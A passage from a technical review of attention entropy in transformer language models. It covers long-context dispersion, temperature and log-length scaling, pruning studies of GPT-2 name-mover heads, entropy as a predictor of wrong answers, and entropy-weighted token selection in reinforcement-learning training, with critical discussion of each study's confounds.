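The gain might be small even if dispersion does a lot of harm, for two reasons. First, the head sometimes gives its highest logit to the wrong item, and extra sharpness then only moves more weight to that item. Second, the most diffuse distributions get no correction. With the coefficients printed in the paper and entropy measured in nats, the formula prescribes no sharpening once entropy exceeds about 5.94, which corresponds to about 380 evenly weighted tokens.

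Gemma 2B showed a similar trend. When Veličković and colleagues asked it for the maximum of a sequence of numbers, the entropy of its first-layer heads rose as the sequence got longer. A rise alone is unremarkable, because the maximum possible entropy also increases with length and many models have their broadest heads in the first layer.

They then fine-tuned Gemma 2B to carry out 30 algorithms written out as text, such as sorting. Adding the correction only at test time did not work well, because numbers in these texts often span several tokens and the temperature was chosen to put all the weight on one. When they also used the correction during fine-tuning, the model did better on nearly all the algorithms. This makes the method more useful, but the result is weaker evidence about what caused the improvement, because the models fine-tuned with and without the correction had learned different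 parameters.

### Texts longer than those in training

Language models have another problem on long texts, which is easy to mistake for dispersion. Most of them use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on the tokens' positions, so that the logits depend on the distance between tokens. A text longer than any in training contains distances that did not occur in training.

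*LM-Infinite* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured both effects in Llama-2, which Meta had trained on texts of about 4K tokens. On scientific papers, the average attention entropy kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the text's length. The largest logits jumped once the texts exceeded 4K tokens. Perplexity was 3.4 at 2K, 3.8 at 4K and about 8,500 at 8K.

The rise in entropy doesn't match this collapse well. A logarithmic curve rises as much from 2K to 4K as from 4K to 8K, yet the first doubling hardly affected the model. Entropy could still be the cause if the model fails only when entropy exceeds the values reached in training, but the jump in the logits is a simpler explanation.

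To separate the two effects, Han and colleagues changed how the original LLaMA, trained on 2K-token texts, handled longer ones. One change made the model treat any distance between tokens beyond 2K as 2K. The other let each token attend only to the first few tokens of the text and the most recent 2K.

When only the number of visible tokens was limited, the loss still exploded just past the training length, even though only the first few tokens were at unfamiliar distances. When only the distances were capped, the loss rose steadily instead. With both changes, it stayed fairly flat. Unfamiliar distances therefore cause the sudden failure, and too many visible tokens cause the slower rise. The slower rise fits dispersion, but hiding most of the text changes much more than entropy.

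### Changing the temperature and nothing else

A model without position encoding allows a cleaner test because longer inputs don't introduce unfamiliar encoded distances. It still gets some information about word order from the causal mask. In *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model of this kind on texts of 2,048 tokens. It worked on texts up to about 20% longer than those in training. Beyond that, perplexity and average attention entropy rose sharply together.

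They then multiplied all the logits by a constant, which is the same as lowering the temperature, and changed nothing else in the model. The table shows perplexity on books.

| Factor applied to the logits | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 326.9 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| 1.2 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 513.7 | over 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 19.0 | 20.2 | 45.3 | 224.1 |
| 1.8 | 30.4 | 42.4 | 69.1 | 198.8 |
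| One per head, tuned for 8K | 15.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 | 721.7 |
| One per head, tuned for 18K | 18.3 | 19.0 | 18.8 | 30.4 |

This is the strongest evidence that overly diffuse attention can cause errors. Adjusting a single factor cut perplexity at 4K tokens from 327 to 16, close to the model's normal level. In the same table, a factor of 1.8 doubled perplexity on texts of the training length, so lower entropy is not better in itself.

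The last two rows come from tuning a separate factor for each of the model's 704 heads, using about 0.03% as much text as the original training. On long texts, entropy settled near 1 in some heads and near 10 in others. The higher value exceeds the maximum possible in nats over 8,192 tokens (ln 8,192 = 9.0), so these values are probably in bits, which would make the effective supports about 2 and 1,000 tokens. Within a layer, the more focused heads tended to get larger factors.

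Separate factors gave higher average entropy but lower perplexity than one factor for all heads. The single factor had evidently sharpened some heads that needed to stay broad. Restoring the model therefore required the right sharpness in each head, and average entropy was a misleading measure of that.

Retrieval depended on sharpness more than perplexity did. Wang and colleagues normally let the tuning sharpen heads but not flatten them. Without this rule, perplexity on books at 16K improved from 30.4 to 25.9, but accuracy at finding a five-digit number hidden in a long text fell from 81% to 53%.

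They also tried the single factor on a similar model with rotary position encoding. Values from 0.8 to 1.4 hardly changed the length at which its entropy turned upwards, and none of them let it handle longer texts. Rescaling positions so that long distances look like familiar ones kept the loss flat and removed the steep rise in entropy. The extra entropy in that model therefore looks like a symptom of the position problem. The same entropy curve thus had different causes in two models that differed only slightly in design.

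### More entropy at the same length

Entropy can also become unusually high without any increase in length. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor*, split a long context into pieces and had Llama-3.1-8B process each one independently. This saves computation and seems natural when the pieces are separate documents. The question at the end could still attend to every token in every piece, so the maximum entropy was practically the same as in ordinary processing.

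Entropy at the question's tokens still rose, and performance fell. With 8K tokens of context, accuracy at retrieving planted items was 99.5% in ordinary processing, 41% when the context was split into eight pieces, and 2% with sixteen. Performance at answering questions from retrieved documents fell less, from 60% to 42% with sixteen pieces. Across different numbers of pieces, average entropy correlated with performance in predicting text at about 0.95.

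That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities depend on the number of pieces, and any two quantities that change steadily with that number would be highly correlated. Zhang and colleagues make the same general point, then test two ways of lowering entropy.

The first method puts the same short prefix in front of every piece, which gives the pieces a common attention sink. A text processed whole has one sink at its start, but pieces processed separately each develop their own. The second method scores the pieces for each question, keeps the best two, and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one.

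Both methods lowered entropy and improved results. With 64 pieces, selecting two raised retrieval from 0% to 25%. This is still far below 99.5%, even though selection sometimes brought entropy below its level in ordinary processing. Keeping only one piece concentrates attention further but gave 22%. For tasks where the model learns a classification from examples in the context, keeping five pieces worked best, presumably because more examples help.

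Both methods change more than entropy. The prefix alters the vectors inside each piece, and selection removes distracting text. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the keys with those from ordinary processing, while keeping the value vectors from the separate pieces. If only the attention weights were damaged, this should have beaten their other methods. It consistently did so only on text prediction, so the values must have been damaged too. High entropy seems to be one cause of the errors here, and lowering it does not remove the others.

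### How fast temperature should change with length

If longer texts disperse attention, the obvious remedy is a temperature that falls as the text grows. The simplest case suggests how fast. Suppose one token should keep a weight of *w* while all the others have equal logits. Its logit must then be higher than theirs by

$$g = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

The necessary gap grows like ln *n*. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) therefore multiplies the logits by *s* ln *n*, where *s* is a constant. *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (2025) credits Su with observing in 2021 that such a factor helps keep entropy the same at different lengths.

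Scaling logits with ln *n* keeps attention about as sharp on longer inputs for some heads but not for others. From 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, ln *n* grows by 9%, so the correction increases logits by 9%. A head that gives 0.9 of its weight to one of 2,048 tokens needs a logit gap of 9.8 between that token and the others, if the others all have equal logits. At twice the length, its top weight would fall to 0.82 without the correction and rise slightly to 0.92 with it. A broad head whose logits follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has an entropy of about ln *n* − 0.5. Doubling the length increases that entropy by 0.69 nats without the correction and still by 0.60 with it.

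Other proposals use factors that grow at rates from $\sqrt{\ln n}$ to $(\ln n)^2$. Going from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens would multiply the logits by 1.19 under $\sqrt{\ln n}$, 1.42 under $\ln n$ and 2.01 under $(\ln n)^2$. In *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) explain the disagreement by how logits cluster near the maximum. They count the competitors within each distance of the highest logit and derive a critical scale from that count. Softmax can't separate the top tokens from each other below that scale, and entropy collapses above it.

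For normally distributed logits, a few tokens start to dominate when the standard deviation reaches about $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, which gives the slowest of the three laws. Finding the largest item requires much faster growth. If the logit rises in proportion to an item's value, the gap to the runner-up shrinks like 1/*n*, so the factor would have to grow about as fast as *n*. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model for tables of data, cites an analysis showing that ln *n* scaling is necessary to keep attention sharp. According to Hayase and Karakida, that is true only for some distributions of logits.

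Measured heads don't follow one law either. In Wang and colleagues' model, the best single factors were about 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 for texts two, four and eight times the training length, while ln *n* was only 1.09, 1.18 and 1.27 times its value at the training length. Vasylenko and colleagues let each head of a 120-million-parameter model learn its own factor for each position. The heads learned clearly different curves, and a straight line in ln *n* fitted many of them badly. The same study also replaces softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, so the theorem's conditions no longer hold.

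Sharper attention can also help when models are trained with it from the start. *Learning to Focus* (2025) trains models with a lower or learned temperature in every attention layer and reports large gains on long-context tasks. As with the fine-tuned Gemma, the whole model adapts to the new temperature, so the gains can't be attributed to lower entropy alone.

### Sharpness in recent long-context models

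Models built for long inputs are trained further on long texts, which may change much more than the sharpness of attention. Tokui and colleagues compared this further training with rescaling the logits at test time, using models with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained the models on 4,096-token texts and then on 262,144-token texts. For comparison, they took the models that had only the first stage of training and rescaled their logits. They averaged the scores over retrieval and other long-context tasks with inputs of 4K to 256K tokens.

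One version of the second stage froze the matrices that produce queries, keys, values and head outputs. With 128-dimensional heads, this training did no better than rescaling the logits (a difference of −0.01 points). With 256- and 512-dimensional heads, it beat rescaling by 4.0 and 7.4 points. Training the attention matrices as well added about 2 points at every head size.

For the narrowest heads, a temperature correction helped as much as training on 8 billion tokens with the attention matrices fixed. For wider heads, that training improved something that a temperature correction can't. Tokui and colleagues also measured attention entropy at 32K and 64K tokens, just before the models produced each of the first three tokens of an answer. They concluded that sharpness doesn't fully explain why wider heads retrieve better. They favor the explanation that wide heads let the rest of the model,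 such as the feed-forward layers, adapt better to long texts.

Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, offer some indirect evidence about the logit spread. They trained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same data, varying only details of the architecture, and then extended all of them to 64K tokens in the same way. On a long-context benchmark with 32K-token inputs, scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Loss on short texts predicted these differences poorly.

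The most harmful single choice involved normalising queries and keys, which many designers do to keep training stable. Adding this to the Llama 3 architecture, along with a change in where the layers normalise their vectors, lowered the score by 3.8 points. Removing both from the Olmo 3 architecture raised its score by 6 points.

Normalisation fixes the length of queries and keys, which limits the spread. For a head with 128 dimensions, before the model's learned rescaling, a logit can't exceed $\sqrt{128}$ = 11.3 in size, so the spread can't exceed 22.6. This limit doesn't force dispersion at 32K tokens, where a spread of 12.6 is enough to give one token 90% of the weight. If dispersion explains the lower scores, it must be because normalisation makes wide spreads harder to learn. Bertsch and colleagues suggest more generally that such choices make attention less expressive, and that several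 of them together do much more damage than one.

### Entropy while a model writes

A model's input also grows as it generates text, because each new token is added to the input for later tokens. In the four small models that Adeseye and colleagues tested, both attention entropy and its maximum, ln *n*, rose within answers. The table compares the two increases from the first fifth of an answer to the last.

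| Model | Rise in attention entropy (nats) | Estimated rise in ln *n* (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.67 | 1.54 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.57 | 1.49 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 | 1.91 | 0.37 |

In every model, entropy rose by less than half as much as its maximum did. The ratio of the two increases was also surprisingly similar across models, given how much their answers differed in length.

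Attention sinks could produce ratios like these. If a head always gives a share *s* of its weight to the first token and spreads the rest evenly, its entropy rises by about (1 − *s*) times the rise in ln *n*. A share of 60% would give a ratio of 0.4, and the first token's share is roughly that large in GPT-2 and the Llama models. Adeseye and colleagues did not separate out the first token, so this is only a possibility. Heads that attend to a fixed number of recent tokens would also lower the ratio, since their entropy doesn't rise with input length.

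They suggest that attention spreads out because later tokens have to integrate more context. The estimates can be explained without any such change in what the heads do. As attention spread out, predictive entropy, the uncertainty about the next token, rose during the answers of Gemma and Qwen but fell during those of Llama and DeepSeek. In DeepSeek it fell from 0.53 to 0.002, so the model's next-token predictions were almost certain by the end of its answers, when its attention was most diffuse.

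## What a head's entropy shows about its computation

It is tempting to conclude from a head's low entropy that the head has learned something useful. The conclusion depends on four premises:

1. A head with low entropy reads only a few tokens.
2. A head that reads only a few tokens selects them by their content.
3. A head that selects tokens by content contributes to the model's output.
4. A head that contributes to the output helps the model get the right answer.

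Each of the four premises is true of many heads but has exceptions, so fewer heads satisfy all four. If each premise held for 80% of heads and the exceptions were independent, all four would hold for only 41%.

In a small model trained on one task, a head's entropy can fall as the head becomes useful. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) follows a one-layer transformer with eight heads as it learns a linear map, in which each row produces one output from certain inputs. When the loss on one row falls to zero, the entropy of two heads falls during the same training steps, and their attention patterns match that row. When the attention scores of the right tokens were artificially raised, the model finished learning in under 1,000 steps, in a setting where the ordinary model had made almost no progress after 10,000.

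The model evidently lacked attention to the right tokens. Steering the heads towards those tokens lowered entropy, but steering them towards equally few wrong tokens would have lowered it just as much. A row of a fixed linear map uses the same positions in every example, so these two heads could be useful without selecting tokens by content.

### Low entropy and reading few tokens

A head's largest attention weight is at least $e^{-H}$, where *H* is its entropy in nats. So a head with an entropy of 0.41 nats gives at least 66% of its weight to one token, and a head with 0.1 nats gives at least 90%.

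But a head's output is a sum of value vectors multiplied by these weights, and the vectors differ in length. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 20. It adds a vector of length 2 to the sum, twice as much as a token with all the weight and a value vector of length 1. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes measuring the length of each token's weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_j f(x_j) \rVert$, where $f(x_j)$ is the token's transformed value vector. Dividing these lengths by their total gives each token's share:

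$$c_j = \frac{\alpha_j \lVert f(x_j) \rVert}{\sum_l \alpha_l \lVert f(x_l) \rVert}$$

The tokens' shares of the total length of the weighted value vectors sum to one, so they also have an entropy, which can differ greatly from the entropy of the attention weights. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its weight to one of 128 tokens and spreads the rest evenly. Its attention entropy is 0.81 nats, an effective support of 2.2 tokens. If the heavily weighted token is an attention sink whose value vector is a twentieth as long as each of the others, it supplies only 31% of the total length. The entropy of the shares is then 3.96 nats, an effective support of 52 tokens. The shares only roughly measure each token's contribution to the head's output, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel.

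A head with low entropy reads few vectors, but it may still draw on many words, because after the first layer a token's vector also holds information that earlier heads copied from other tokens. For example, a head that puts all its weight on a full stop could be reading a summary of the whole sentence.

### Reading few tokens and selecting them by content

Heads that follow grammar are the best evidence for the second premise. One BERT head links direct objects to their verbs far more accurately than any fixed-distance rule does, so it must respond to the words themselves.

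Low entropy is not enough to show that a head selects by content. The standard counterexample is GPT-2's previous-token head (layer 4, head 11), which is focused but has almost the same pattern for any text. Vig and Belinkov had expected heads that attend by position to align poorly with grammar. Two heads in the first layer fit this expectation. The head that attends to the current token scores 4% on their grammar measure, and the head that spreads its weight evenly scores 10%. But the previous-token head has the highest score in the model, because adjacent words are so often related. A high grammar score is therefore not enough to show that a head selects by content either.

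A more direct test is to remove a head's ability to respond to content. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) replaces the attention matrices of pretrained models with constant ones, because performance should drop a lot if the models rely heavily on attention. The same test works on a single head, using its average weight for each pair of positions. It would almost certainly change very little for the previous-token head, whose variability score of 0.004 means that its weights on a given text differ from its average pattern by only 0.4% of the total. Vig and Belinkov computed this score over the first ten tokens of each sentence, excluding the weight on the first token. The direct-object head, with its weights fixed, could no longer adjust to changes in the verb's position.

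### Selecting tokens and contributing to the output

Focused heads tend to have longer output vectors than broad ones, which suggests that they contribute more. Attention sinks are the obvious exception, and a less obvious one comes from TabPFN-2.5, a transformer for tables that Gupta and colleagues studied. It has 18 layers, each with three heads that attend between groups of columns.

On a simple task with the target *y* = *ab* + *c*, Heads 0 and 2 were both very selective in the first layer. Each had a normalised entropy of 0.22, which with four groups is an effective support of about 1.4. Gupta and colleagues then removed one head at a time. Removing Head 2 from the first layer changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times as much as removing Head 0 or Head 1 from any layer. Removing Head 0 from the first layer had almost no effect, although it was as selective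 there as Head 2.

Activation patching, a different kind of intervention, gave a different answer. Researchers run the model on a corrupted input, replace one head's output with its output from the clean input, and measure how far the prediction recovers. All three heads mattered about equally at their best layers, with recoveries of 0.228, 0.196 and 0.228 standard deviations. Patching tests whether a head's output carries information that can restore the prediction, while removal tests whether the prediction depends on the head when the input is uncorrupted. Head 2 had its largest patching effect in layer 6, where its entropy was also lowest, but its largest removal effect in layer 0.

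Selective attention isn't sufficient for a head to matter, and the results of Gupta and colleagues suggest it isn't necessary either, although they conclude that it is "necessary but not sufficient". Head 1's normalised entropy was at least 0.61 in every layer they report, yet removing the head changed the predictions by up to 0.016 standard deviations on this task and 0.035 on one with 50 features. These effects are small, but larger than the effect of removing the very selective Head 0 from the first layer. Both tasks are synthetic, so the effects may differ in size on real tables.

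### Contributing to the output and helping

A head can have a large effect on a model and still make it worse. When Michel and colleagues masked heads one at a time in a translation model, half of the significant changes were improvements. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues found something similar in StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models (*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, 2026). They trained a separate network to recognise patterns in the attention matrices, used the patterns to predict whether a completion of Java code would be right, and used this prediction to choose which heads to switch off. Switching off a few heads raised accuracy by up to 13.6%, but accuracy collapsed when they switched off too many.

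Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, give the clearest case of focused heads that contribute a lot in the wrong direction. They tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands someone a drink, so the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had traced the ability to complete such sentences to 26 heads. The most important are the "name movers", which attend to the right name and copy it to the output.

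In the intact model, the name movers fit the premise well. Together they add 3.58 to the logit of the right name relative to the wrong one, and the model prefers the right name in 94.8% of 300 sentences. But the same model also has "negative name movers", which lower the difference between the two logits by 2.09. These heads may be useful for limiting overconfidence, but they don't help on this task.

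Faumi and Sumanathilaka then pruned parts of the model without retraining it. They removed attention heads in some versions and neurons from the feed-forward layers (MLPs) in others, choosing them either at random or by magnitude, smallest weights first. The table shows some of the results. Entropy is averaged over all heads, and perplexity is measured on simple children's stories.

| Removed from GPT-2 | Mean entropy (nats) | Weight on the first token | Right name preferred | Perplexity |
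|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.01 | 0.42 | 94.8% | 11.5 |
| 30% of neurons, by magnitude | 2.19 | 0.39 | 17.7% | 74.6 |
| 70% of neurons, at random | 1.48 | 0.55 | 47.9% | 1,126 |
| 30% of heads, by magnitude | 2.71 | 0.27 | 51.4% | 23.4 |
| 70% of heads, by magnitude | 3.56 | 0.10 | 47.9% | 83.8 |
| 70% of heads, at random | 3.54 | 0.15 | 41.6% | 538.4 |

Removing 30% of neurons by magnitude left all 26 heads in place and raised entropy by only 0.17 nats, but it cut accuracy to 17.7%, far below chance. The name movers were still focused and copied a name, but usually the wrong one. One (layer 9, head 6) now gave 65% of its weight to the wrong name and 5% to the right one, and another gave 60% and 12%. The name movers' combined contribution fell from +3.58 to −1.10.

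Two other versions of the model had the same accuracy, 47.9%, although their entropies were 1.48 and 3.56 nats. Across these models, mean entropy is a very poor indicator of whether the model can still do the task.

The cause of the reversal is less certain. Faumi and Sumanathilaka say that magnitude pruning removes the largest neurons, which give the heads the information they need to find the right name. But they describe the method as removing the neurons with the smallest weights. Magnitude pruning may instead have concentrated the damage in a few layers, because it ranked neurons across the whole model, while random pruning removed the same share from each layer. A network trained to reconstruct the original model's internal vectors had a relative error of 0.44 in layer 1 before pruning and 156 afterwards, so at least one early layer had changed drastically.

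The same pruned model's accuracy also fell from 94.0% to 0.2% on a second task, completing a range of years with a later year. In GPT-2 this ability depends mostly on the feed-forward layers, so accuracy could fall this far without any change in attention.

### Removed heads that still count in the average

When Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 70% of the heads, mean entropy rose from 2.01 to about 3.5 nats. Much of this rise comes from how they removed the heads, not from the model attending more broadly. They set each removed head's query and key weights to zero, which makes its logits practically equal, and softmax turns equal logits into even attention. The head's output weights are also zero, so it no longer affects the output, but its near-maximal entropy still counts in the average.

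We can estimate the size of this effect by dividing the rise in entropy by the share of heads removed. With magnitude pruning, entropy rose by 0.69 nats with 30% of heads removed, 1.13 with 50% and 1.55 with 70%. That is 2.3, 2.3 and 2.2 nats per removed head. We would expect a nearly constant figure if only the removed heads had changed. With random pruning, the figures vary more, at 2.0, 2.7 and 2.2.

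Faumi and Sumanathilaka recognise that zeroed weights produce even attention, but they also say that pruning destroys the attention sink. The average attention weight on the first token fell from 0.42 to 0.15 when 70% of the heads were removed at random. If the remaining 30% had kept an average of 0.42, they alone would have contributed 0.13 to the overall average. The fall therefore doesn't show that any surviving head lost its sink.

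They report that "effective support" rises from 11.4 to about 51 tokens. They define it as the exponential of the mean entropy, but a mean entropy of 2.013 gives $e^{2.013} \approx 7.5$ tokens. The reported figures are probably averages of each head's own effective support, so heads with broad attention dominate them.

Averaging over only the remaining heads avoids the problem, and mean entropy can still rise. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2. On text the model had memorised, the mean entropy of active heads rose from 1.27 to 3.53 nats. They argue that removing low-entropy heads can't explain this rise, because their pruning method didn't use entropy. That doesn't follow, because the heads removed as redundant could still have had low entropy.

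But some of the change is real, because total entropy rose even though heads were removed. All 1,200 heads had a combined entropy of 1,528 nats before pruning, and the 471 survivors had 1,664 nats afterwards. Entropy can't be negative, so the survivors had at most 1,528 nats before pruning, and their average must have risen by at least 0.29 nats. Comparing the same 471 heads before and after pruning would give the exact increase.

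### Predicting right and wrong answers

Entropy can be useful even when it doesn't explain what a head does. Ostmeier and colleagues tested whether it predicts if a model's answer is correct. They averaged their converted Rényi entropy over all heads and expected higher values for wrong answers. They scored the predictions with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

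Over five models and five sets of questions, the average was 0.736. The model's own statement of how certain it was reached 0.655, predictive entropy 0.646, and the best of the other methods that need no training 0.685. The results depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Attention entropy | Predictive entropy | Stated certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.815 | 0.580 | 0.708 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.821 | 0.628 | 0.762 |
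| Qwen3-32B | 0.800 | 0.576 | 0.613 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.733 | 0.706 | 0.645 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.723 | 0.543 |

The method worked well on Qwen3 but hardly at all on Llama, where predictive entropy worked much better. Ostmeier and colleagues note that Llama is the only one of the five models that doesn't write out its reasoning before it answers, but they don't explain the difference in results.

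Length could be part of the explanation. Models may write more when a question is hard, and later tokens can attend to more tokens, which the converted entropy isn't adjusted for. Long reasoning would then raise the score even if the heads behaved the same way. Qwen3's reasoning averaged between about 200 and 520 tokens, depending on the model and the questions, while Llama's answers averaged only 9 to 48 tokens, so length could affect their scores less. Adding a simple token count to the comparison methods would show how much of the 0.8 comes from length.

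Ostmeier and colleagues also trained a classifier on the separate entropies of all heads. It averaged 0.867 on the kinds of questions it was trained on, nearly the same as a classifier trained on the model's internal vectors (0.868). On other kinds of questions, it did no better than the plain average. The paper gives two different figures for the internal-vector classifier on those questions, 0.739 and 0.62, so it isn't clear which classifier generalizes better.

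For Llama, the trained classifier reached 0.879 on general-knowledge questions and 0.858 on questions with passages to read. The entropies of Llama's individual heads therefore contain much more information about correctness than their average, which contains almost none. Perhaps some heads are broader when the answer is wrong and others when it is right, or perhaps only a few heads are informative and averaging them with the rest obscures the difference. If heads do differ in direction, that is a problem for the theory behind the method, in which higher entropy should always be a bad sign.

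In theory, training leaves diffuse attention patterns open to further change, so an answer that depends on them is less likely to rest on something the model has learned. Ostmeier and colleagues tested this on five training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, using 1,000 general-knowledge questions. On the tenth of questions where the model had improved most from one checkpoint to the next, the converted entropy fell by 0.0035 more than on the middle 80%. The difference is statistically very clear but tiny on a scale from 0 to 1. On the tenth where the model had worsened most, entropy changed about as much as in the middle group, although the theory might lead us to expect a rise.

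### Memorised text

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro compared text that models had memorised with text they had not. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given its first tokens, reproduced the next ones exactly. Average entropy per head was lower on memorised text by 0.13 nats (about 6%) in Pythia-2.8B and 0.02 nats (about 2%) in GPT-2-XL. The difference was far larger in the number of attention distributions with more than 95% of the weight on one token, which was 1.40 times as high on memorised text in Pythia and 1.76 times as high in GPT-2-XL. This difference barely shows in mean entropy because the mean also includes the broader distributions.

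The model's output separates memorised text from other text even more clearly. In Pythia, the gap between the logits of the two most likely next tokens averaged 8.8 on memorised text and 2.0 on other text. In GPT-2-XL, the averages were 7.7 and 2.0. Memorised text is, almost by definition, easier for the model to predict, so attention may be sharper on it only because it is predictable. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did not compare it with text that was equally predictable but not memorised, and they call their account correlational.

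Pruning doesn't settle the question, because removing heads changes much more than entropy. Given 32 tokens, GPT-2-XL reproduced 5,540 sequences before the 729 heads were removed and 473 afterwards, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 10.1 to 9.2. The entropy gap also reversed, with attention now 0.10 nats broader on the memorised text. Removing the same number of heads at random left only 330 reproduced sequences, because it damaged the model so badly that perplexity rose to 147.

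### Hard problems

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured a problem's difficulty by how many of 14 models solved it. They computed average attention entropy in six models on 200 problems each, covering mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. In all six models, attention tended to be more diffuse on harder problems, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.48 between entropy and the number of models that solved a problem. Entropy accounted for about 17% to 23% of the variance in difficulty.

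The consistency across the six models is impressive, but they all received the same kinds of problems, so the same confounder could affect all of them. Usama and Chang's formula doesn't correct for length, so if the harder problems were also longer, length alone would produce a correlation of the same sign in every model. A simple check would be to divide the entropy by its maximum and compute the correlation separately for each kind of problem.

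Usama and Chang also found that different models have more similar internal vectors on hard problems than on easy ones, and they use entropy to explain this. If attention is nearly even, heads in every model do roughly the same averaging. The explanation is plausible, but in mathematics the models were more similar on easy problems. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike. Entropy then explains only part of the pattern, and they acknowledge that the entropy analysis is correlational.

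### Which tokens to learn from

Li and colleagues used entropy to choose which tokens a model learns from. They trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to mathematics problems and is rewarded according to whether the final answer is right. The reward applies to the whole answer, so training normally treats all its tokens alike. They ranked the tokens of each answer by normalised entropy and tried training on only some of them. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

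| Tokens used for learning | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 34.4 |
| Random 20% | 33.7 |
| 20% with the lowest attention entropy | 31.7 |
| 20% with the highest attention entropy | 22.1 |
| 20% with the highest predictive entropy | 34.4 |
| All, with weights that depend on attention entropy | 37.2 to 37.4 |

Training on the low-entropy tokens was stable but levelled off early. With only the high-entropy tokens, five of eight runs collapsed. The other three averaged 35.8, and on AIME, the hardest benchmark, they scored 12.3, compared with 5.8 for ordinary training. These three runs can't be treated as typical, but they suggest that the high-entropy tokens contain something useful. Training on only the first or last fifth of each answer didn't reproduce these results, so position alone doesn't explain them.

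Li and colleagues got their best results, an average score of 37.2, by keeping all tokens and giving more weight to low-entropy tokens early in training and to high-entropy tokens later. They chose this order because they expected low-entropy tokens to stabilise the early steps. But the reverse order did almost as well, averaging 36.9. It scored lower on AIME but higher on the other three benchmarks. A fixed preference for high-entropy tokens scored 35.8. The main results don't include a run that gives the same changing weights to randomly chosen tokens, which would show how much of the gain depends on entropy.

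This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation, because Li and colleagues used entropy to decide how the model learned and the result changed. It shows that entropy can pick out tokens with different effects on training, but not that their entropy causes those effects. Because they averaged the attention weights over all heads in a layer before computing entropy, the result doesn't show what any one head does.

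### Predictors that are not causes

A feature inside a model can predict the model's behaviour well without causing it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well: the string has as many opening as closing brackets, or the brackets are also properly nested. Models with heads whose attention tracked where the nesting broke down usually followed the nesting rule on new strings where the two rules gave different answers.

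But when the researchers removed these heads, they found that some kinds suppressed the nesting rule instead of supporting it. In a second experiment, with models that turned English statements into questions, removing the predictive heads didn't change the models' behaviour on new sentences. The attention patterns reliably indicated which rule a model had learned, but the model didn't necessarily use them to apply the rule.

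Usama and Chang found a similar gap for correctness. A linear classifier trained on one model's internal vectors was 66% accurate at predicting whether another model's answer was right, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the directions the classifier used, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers changed, so the models made little use of this information.

High attention entropy can be useful for predicting errors even if nobody knows why the two are correlated. A hospital could use it to flag doubtful answers, provided that the correlation holds on the hospital's own questions. But anyone who wants to correct the errors by sharpening attention needs to know why the correlation exists.

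### Changing entropy and target separately

Removing a head isn't enough to find out whether its entropy matters, since that takes away its weights, its value vectors and its output all at once. A better test changes entropy while the ranking of the tokens stays the same. Temperature does this. For logits $z_j$ and temperature τ, entropy is

$$H(\tau) = \ln \sum_j e^{z_j/\tau} - \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_j \alpha_j z_j$$

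When we differentiate this, the terms that contain the average logit cancel, and only the variance remains:

$$\frac{dH}{d\tau} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\alpha}(z)}{\tau^3} \ge 0$$

*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), which flattens attention to make models forget, proves this formula. Raising the temperature raises entropy unless all logits are equal, but it doesn't change which token has the largest weight.

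*Counting Circuits* (2026) uses temperature to sharpen heads that help models count objects in images. It multiplies each chosen head's logits by the product of the head's importance score and a constant of at least 1. This lowers entropy only if the product is greater than 1, so attention could become broader in a head with a low importance score.

The opposite test changes where a head attends but keeps its entropy exactly the same, by exchanging the attention weights of two tokens. In the pruned GPT-2 that prefers the wrong name, researchers could exchange the weight on "Mary" with the larger of the two weights on "John" in each name mover. If the model then chose "Mary", the error would come from where the heads attend.

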